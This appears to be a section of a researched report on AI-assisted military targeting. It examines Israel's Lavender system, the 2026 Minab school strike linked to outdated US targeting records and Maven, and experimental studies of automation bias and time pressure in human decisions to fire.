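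Commanders also had trouble knowing when to ask for a person's opinion, because reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. Soldiers sometimes compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of suspects in Lavender's database. The face matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active militants.

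The army could have caught some of the mistakes by asking informants about only the suspects against whom the evidence was weakest. Asking about every name would have been slow, and some informants lie. Telephone calls could sometimes have helped too. The soldier who described the traffic-light system said that, without AI, the military might have phoned people to see whether they were at home, which would have been more accurate but taken much longer.

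### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say it is completely false that their systems choose targets autonomously or are used for unlawful attacks. In a statement from June 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. They say that staff update it regularly and verify its data. According to the IDF, it is not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack, and being in it is not enough to make someone a target.

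Under the Intelligence Directorate's procedures, a trained analyst must always identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. The rules do not allow technology to make that decision. For the Gospel, the IDF specify that the analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of each suggestion. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after considering legal, humanitarian and other advice. Each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, and the procedures forbid approving whole categories of strikes at once.

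The IDF argue that the tools make analysts' work more precise and reduce mistakes, because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, hides among civilians and leaves more data than people could sort by hand. In an earlier reply to +972 and Local Call, they denied that a kill list existed.

Much of this reply is about rules, whereas the officers described practice in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them. The two sides disagree more directly about what the software does. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the IDF denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, whose speaker described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". He said that his unit ranked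 the results and set a threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions.

### The dispute over the seconds

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite the Post's investigation.

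It supports them in part. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and five hours is enough for a real investigation, so not everyone relied on a 20-second check all the time. B.'s figure also covered only the check on the target, before the estimate of civilian harm. But the Post's sources confirmed that at times the only check was whether the target was male, which takes much less than three minutes. The evidence fits a process that varied between units and from week to week better than one in which every check took 20 seconds or every target got a careful review.

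Kahn and colleagues' claim about the commanders is better supported, because it fits B.'s testimony about lowering the threshold. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made a similar point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, saying that people decide how the army uses the systems. The accepted confidence level and the review time affect each other, though. If a lower threshold raised the share of wrong matches from 10% to 20%, reviewers who checked only whether the target was male would miss most of the extra mistakes.

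The officers and the IDF agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence on suspected militants, and that people approve the strikes. The Post's sources support the officers on the score and the reduced checks, though some people may have spoken to both publications. The 10% error rate rests on the officers' account of an internal check. It is unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, how many of those were civilians, and how long the minimal checks lasted. One officer said that mass strikes on junior militants happened only in the first week or two. That is hard to reconcile with other officers' accounts that the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that officers were tracking everyone on them some weeks later.

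### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

An Associated Press investigation based on internal company information found that in March 2024 the Israeli military's use of AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level before the 7 October attack (Fortune, 2025). This figure does not show how carefully anyone checked a target. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, a peer-reviewed legal study (Andersin, 2025), still found reports about Lavender limited and difficult to verify.

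The death toll is less disputed now than it was. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Ben Daniel cites reports that Israeli military officials had accepted a figure of about 70,000 in January. He argues that AI made killing on this scale possible and that human approval of each strike reveals little about who is dying. Lavender's contribution can't be determined from the overall toll, because the army also bombed targets from other sources and its commanders decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill.

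More insiders speak in the documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. The larger number of witnesses makes it less likely that the original six were describing isolated experiences, but Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, so the film is not a fully independent check on it. Records of how long analysts kept each file open, if the software stored them, could settle much of the dispute about review time.

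## The Minab school strike, 2026: human knowledge that never reached the decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base. Anonymous officials said American targeting records still listed the building as military.

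Israeli officers often knew little about the people Lavender identified. The Minab building, by contrast, had been in American records for years, and at least one American analyst had reportedly noticed that it had changed.

### How a site becomes a target in Maven

The Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, electronic communications and other data into one map of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's account of a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It also takes in text from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents.

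A fixed site usually starts as a database record, whereas a moving missile launcher may first appear in Maven as a detection for an analyst to check. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official who said that specialised analysts designate such buildings years in advance, with layers of oversight. After that, a building may go unreviewed until someone considers striking it.

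Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said the Minab compound would have been a target of this second kind. They also said the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets.

The person who approves a strike accepts a location, a weapon and a unit to deliver it, along with the record of what the place is. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and the Army's exercises suggested that far fewer people could do the work. But faster planning does not update the record. If a map shows live radar data beside a seven-year-old description, a user can easily assume both are current.

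The Pentagon's most recent published accuracy figures for Maven appear to be from 2024, when the software was much less accurate than human analysts. Those figures are now out of date, but even a perfect score would have had little bearing on Minab, because they measured how well the software recognised objects in images and the mistake in Minab was about who used a building.

### The evidence from the site

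There is strong public evidence that an American missile hit the school. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at around the time of the attacks on the naval base. Photographs from Iran show missile fragments that match the remains of American Tomahawk cruise missiles found in Yemen, according to Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that neither Israel nor Iran has similar missiles.

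The US military's own map of its strikes, shared at a Pentagon press conference on 4 March, has a red diamond where Minab is. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. President Trump has suggested, without offering evidence, that images of the fragments could be "AI generated".

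The death toll is less certain, partly because the counts with a named origin come from Iran. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* repeats Iranian state media's report of at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, or 182 people. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave a total of at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* gives more than 165, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180. The lowest detailed count, 156 civilians including 120 children, appears without a source in O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its findings, so there is no official American figure.

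### The 2019 note

Public information was enough to show that the building was a school. Reuters found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance, according to a CNN report of 7 July that Common Dreams summarises.

An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

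The Los Angeles Times report is probably Bloomberg's work, because The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) replied to questions from Bloomberg. Reports credited to either outlet should therefore count as one investigation. The note itself is not public.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine asked why the department had ignored the analyst's concerns, which implies that someone with authority over the target knew of them. According to The Decoder, nobody with that authority saw the note. If a superior read the note and dismissed it, the military needs a better way of handling dissent, but that would not have helped if the note stayed in a separate tool where later reviewers did not see it. It is unclear whether the analyst also told a supervisor.

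The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, three years after the fence was visible, and should already have shown that the school was separate from the base. In that case, the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. Someone still had to notice the fence, ask what it meant and change the record. Reviewers who started from a record that listed the building as military may have checked only that it was still standing. More reviews of that kind would add little to the first, just as the crew members on USS Vincennes who repeated the report of a descending aircraft may have added little to it.

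People in the government knew about the database's weaknesses. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

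Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the military had also neglected targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### The warnings before the strike

Central Command used outdated DIA information to create the coordinates for the strike, according to two people who described the inquiry's preliminary findings to CNN. It had at least two opportunities to catch the error, one of which was vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the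 first day of a campaign.

The other opportunity was a final human review, which normally takes place 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who notice something odd can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one before this strike. A reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to ask.

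CNN reported on 7 July, citing three anonymous sources, that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The officers put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Harici calls them automated. Both outlets and Common Dreams were retelling CNN's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

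If CNN's sources are right, the software had flagged the targets as doubtful, and people overrode it and attacked. The sources describe haste rather than distrust of the software, although rejecting a correct warning resembles algorithm aversion.

The warning was probably not very informative. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If many records carried the same alert, it could not have singled out the school, only shown commanders that all those records needed to be checked again. An alert that an analyst had reported a change of use at this particular building would have been much harder to ignore, but that information was in a tool that had no link to the target database.

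### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that 20 reviewers (an invented number) had been on duty at all times and had seen every target for the first time that day. One reviewer could have spent about 29 minutes on each target, which is plenty of time to find a school's website.

The work was spread less evenly, since planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war. The Minab site had reportedly passed several reviews by then.

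The pace did matter for updating the old records. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, 1,000 sites would take 333 hours, or just over two eight-hour days for twenty analysts. The time per site is again invented, and some sites would take far longer, but the job was not obviously too big for a command planning a war.

Commanders also had more control over the deadline than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew thought a missile was a minute away, whereas the US and Israel chose when to start the war. Their commanders could have begun the checks earlier, assigned more people to them, or left unchecked sites out of the first wave of strikes.

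There was a case for speed, because surviving leaders and launchers can scatter after a surprise attack like the first day's strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped his officers to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The risk of scattering is a good reason to hurry strikes on people and vehicles, but a weaker one for a building, which will still be there the next day, although the forces inside a base may not be.

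Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Postponing strikes on a few doubtful buildings on the first day probably would not have changed that.

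The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Under a 2022 plan, it hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. It is uncertain whether they would have saved the school, but a map of civilians around the naval base should have included a school next door.

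### Whether to blame AI, people or the Pentagon

O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. O'Connor gives some detail about the first two but does not explain what anyone relied on AI to do.

Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Officials who spoke to The New York Times a week earlier also thought the cause was ordinary human error and unlikely to be new technology. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can and a simple internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible for software connected to the internet and to current satellite images, but software that worked only from the official database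 would have repeated the error.

Nobody has shown publicly that a classifier labelled the school as military or that a language model recommended it. Accounts of Claude's part in the first day's strikes differ. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets, whereas Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. Both could be true if "suggested" means selecting sites from lists people had already compiled. In that case, the software could have moved the Minab site up the list without independently assessing what the building was.

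In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, blames the Pentagon rather than AI because the Pentagon designed the process for choosing targets. She thinks bad data probably caused the strike, and that AI lets bad data do more damage, faster. Adding a person to approve the result does not solve the problem, because people defer to machines and read ambiguous facts as support for what they already believe. The Pentagon knew how to reduce such errors. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. The Pentagon then dismantled the programme that grew out of this kind of work.

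Crootof attributes the Vincennes disaster largely to automation bias and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but crew members entered that label themselves. This error does not weaken her main claim, because the ship's displays and procedures also made the crew's mistake easier to make.

Crootof's explanation fits the reported facts best, because it covers the unconnected tool, the neglected database and the bypassed warnings. It would also hold if the inquiry later found that AI had played some part. But it can understate individual responsibility. If senior officers did read the warnings and set them aside to save time, they are responsible for that choice, and would have been even with a better database.

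AI may still have contributed by allowing a faster pace. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

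The satellite images, the missile fragments, the school's website and the Pentagon's strike map are public, but the claims about the outdated record, the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings come from anonymous officials or from reports of the unpublished inquiry. The outdated record has the most support. CNN, the Associated Press and The New York Times all reported it, and two people told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was the probable cause. Some of these outlets may have spoken to the same officials.

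### The inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that they completed the first two within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such an important strike.

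Cohen heard two explanations. One source said that Pentagon leaders were in "damage control" and remembered that a DIA assessment the year before had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, replaced the third stage because the investigation had to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. That was a reasonable concern, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But the first source said that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

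The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, the US official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and had several layers, which needed further examination.

Meanwhile, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had said in interviews. Cohen's sources thought this information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. If so, knowledge about a bad target again failed to reach the people choosing targets, this time because their own headquarters had restricted it.

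Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Kaine asked for answers by 14 August on how analysts can raise concerns about a target and what happens when they do. Trump said that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". The Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

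Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

On 16 September members of Congress heard testimony on the wider subject at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses, including Feldstein, came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. No Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the hearing offered little chance to learn what Central Command's reviewers had seen in February.

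### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of the overhaul in September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command has added more open-source intelligence, which could include a school's website. It has also tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

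These checks address the error in Minab quite directly. A computer can quickly compare a target with public maps or websites, and the comparison doesn't depend on an analyst having used the right tool in 2019. But it will miss civilian buildings with no online presence, and it will sometimes flag real military sites because a map is wrong or an enemy has posted a false listing. Analysts will need time to work out which flags are correct.

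Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst uses it to discover that a building is now a school, someone has to change the record separately, or the next person to use the database may find the old description. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets and that commanders decide whether to strike. It is unclear whether a commander can still approve a target while one of the new warnings is unresolved, as commanders reportedly did in February.

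## Experiments on AI advice, deadlines and decisions to fire

Experimenters can use simulated targets to test how extra time affects decisions. They cannot repeat the Minab strike with an extra day for review, or the first weeks in Gaza with 20 minutes for every name. In a simulation, they know the right answers, decide when the machine will be wrong, and can give some people more time than others. But nobody's life depends on the answers, and most participants are students or paid volunteers.

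### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. The drone flew to 12 places, some occupied by enemies and some by civilian allies. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been.

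Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion, and they answered and rated their confidence again. After hearing from the robot once more, they decided whether to fire or withdraw. They could think about the last photograph for as long as they liked. They were not told whether their decisions were right.

The robot said that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were up to the participant. It actually processed no images, and it disagreed with the participant on half of the flights, whether or not the participant was right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

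| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

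When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so their accuracy hardly changed. The fall from 72.1% to 53.8% therefore applies only to the half of the flights where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 flights, accuracy in the first experiment would have fallen to about 63%.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Half of the students sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot and the others saw a projection of it, with no clear difference in how often they gave way. In the second experiment, people who had the humanoid on their screen reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements. The figure was 68.9% for those who had a talking machine with cameras and 65.1% for those who had the same machine giving its opinions in a text box.

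The students' confidence in their first answers mattered more. It averaged 55 out of 100 overall, 66 among those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed, and 49 among those who changed them. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although the agreement was worthless.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and they thought people might have noticed that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty. The fault would have been hard to notice. If the robot had been as accurate as the average student, both would have been right on about 52% of flights and both wrong on about 8%, so they would have agreed on roughly seven flights out of 12. They actually agreed on six, and a difference of one flight is too small to conclude much from.

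People in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. It is reasonable for someone to defer to an adviser they believe is better at a task, so their mistake was mostly in believing that the robot was better. Without feedback, they had almost no way to correct that belief.

Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist a machine's bad advice to attack more than its bad advice to hold back. To reduce overtrust, they propose making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. But their participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and they still changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed.

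### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a different task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

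After most rounds, respondents read a short text giving the opinion of an AI or a human analyst. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The opinion was right or wrong at random. Respondents could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The modelled chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures measure willingness to change an answer, though, and many changes were improvements because the advice was often right.

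Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The counts below come from the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
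|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right advice counted as rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are low partly because they seem to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had advice, which is close to the 516 in the table. The model used only rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so its rates are about twice as high. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

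The rejection figures have a more serious problem. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most rounds correct advice would have confirmed their answer and given them no reason to change it. Yet if half of their 516 rounds came with correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, however good they are, so the cadets should have had about 260 such rounds. The count of rejections therefore probably includes many cases in which people agreed with the AI. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, people may also keep an answer against advice because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. These problems make it doubtful that algorithm aversion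 was far more common than automation bias, as they conclude.

The difference between cadets and civilians when the advice was wrong is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, though the difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for this. However, the civilians took part in 2022 and came from nine countries, while the cadets took part three years later, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets were also volunteers (45% of those invited) who earned a small course bonus. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but say they can't prove it.

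One result suggests that the cadets used advice sensibly. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference to either group.

### Why people gave way more to the robot

People working with the robot changed their answers in about 60% of disagreements, whereas the cadets followed wrong advice in 8.3% of rounds. These rates are not directly comparable, because wrong advice sometimes matches a person's wrong first answer, which leaves nothing to change. If cadets and civilians were right as often in the test as in practice, the cadets abandoned a correct answer in roughly 11% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and the civilians in roughly 35%. On that estimate, the gap between the civilians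 and the people working with the robot is much smaller, though still large.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what participants could check. In the aircraft task, they could compare visible features with a guide, but in the drone task the symbol was gone, and looking longer at the photograph would not reveal it. Participants who doubted the robot could rely only on their memory of what they had seen for two-thirds of a second.

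The cadets had also learned from practice that they were fairly good at the task. The people paired with the robot had no such feedback, and many of their first answers were close to guesses. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

The robot was also more insistent. It might say that it still disagreed, or thank a participant for changing an answer, and it spoke again before the decision to fire. But the version that used only a text box was almost as influential, so the robot's manner can explain only a small part of the result.

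The time limit does not explain the gap, because the people who deferred to the AI more often had no time limit. Extra time helps a reviewer who has something to examine. An analyst with old and new satellite pictures of a building could use ten more minutes to look for a fence, but an officer with only a name and a score could do little with extra time unless it was long enough to get more evidence.

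### When a deadline makes people rely on the machine

Time pressure makes people worse at finding things even without a machine. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, people searched for a T among Ls twice in a row. Their accuracy fell steadily as the deadline tightened, with a larger drop in the second search than in the first. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes the same speed-accuracy trade-off across tasks from X-ray screening to searches for shapes.

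One reason is that people look at less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants had 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag. They uncovered the image with a mouse, which showed how much of it they had inspected. Time pressure made them search a smaller area, according to the summary in *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*.

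People might lean more on a machine when they have less evidence of their own. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which participants applied a list of rules to choose a medicine for an imaginary alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

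In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned red when the 60 seconds were up but did not stop them. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. The accuracy scores below give half credit for the weaker medicine, and "poor advice" means any recommendation that was not the best one.

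| | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Poor advice followed, no timers | Poor advice followed, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The timers clearly increased reliance on poor advice when the AI gave its advice first. When people answered first, the increase was smaller and could have been chance. Average accuracy hardly changed in either group, partly because following the AI also led people to the best medicine more often than not. A commander who looked only at average accuracy would therefore miss that people were much more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

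With the timers on, people spent 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered before the AI and 41 seconds when the AI answered first. A targeting cell that had people answer first would have to review fewer targets per hour or use more reviewers.

Some people were consistently more inclined than others to follow poor advice, and Swaroop and colleagues could use the first half of the session to predict who they would be in the second. On hard puzzles with timers, these people scored 55% when the AI went first and 70% when they went first themselves. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests an army could usefully test its reviewers for this tendency.

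### When a deadline has little effect, or the opposite one

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases reliance on AI. One explanation is that a deadline can fall at different points in the decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time for reconsidering afterwards usually made people rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine providers, cites the same pattern, in which people with more time to decide were more likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's.

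This makes sense if people start from the first answer they have and need time to move away from it. People in a hurry would then tend to keep the machine's answer if they saw it first, but may keep their own, right or wrong, if they answered before seeing the machine's. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Rastogi and others in which people who saw an AI's prediction made better use of their own knowledge when they had more time.

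In their 2022 experiments, Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray of a bag. Rosbach and colleagues cite these experiments as an example of reduced reliance. When the machine's advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered people's performance with or without the machine's help. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only for people working without a machine. But people and machine together mostly did worse than the machine alone, and time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

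The machine's reliability also matters. In a simulated drone search for targets, people under time pressure depended more on automated advice, which improved their results when the automation was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar 2009 finding by Rice and Keller. With plenty of time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while under time pressure they tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid. A short deadline can therefore stop people from wrongly overruling the machine, but only if someone has already established that the machine is reliable in those conditions.

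### Larger errors, though not more of them

Most of these tasks had a small set of possible answers. Targeting also requires numerical estimates, such as how many civilians are in a building, and a machine can pull an estimate part of the way towards its own figure. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

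If an analyst first estimates ten civilians, the machine's estimate is two, and the analyst settles on six, the weight given to the machine's estimate is (6 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the machine, and 1 means they adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors using an AI to assess cancer risk.

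One experiment is valuable because its participants were professionals. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but it also led experts to replace a correct estimate with an incorrect one about 7% of the time.

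The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors they caused larger. Experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time, though still slightly less than their own first estimate. If the same holds for estimates of civilian harm, counting how often analysts overruled the software would miss part of the effect of hurrying them. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

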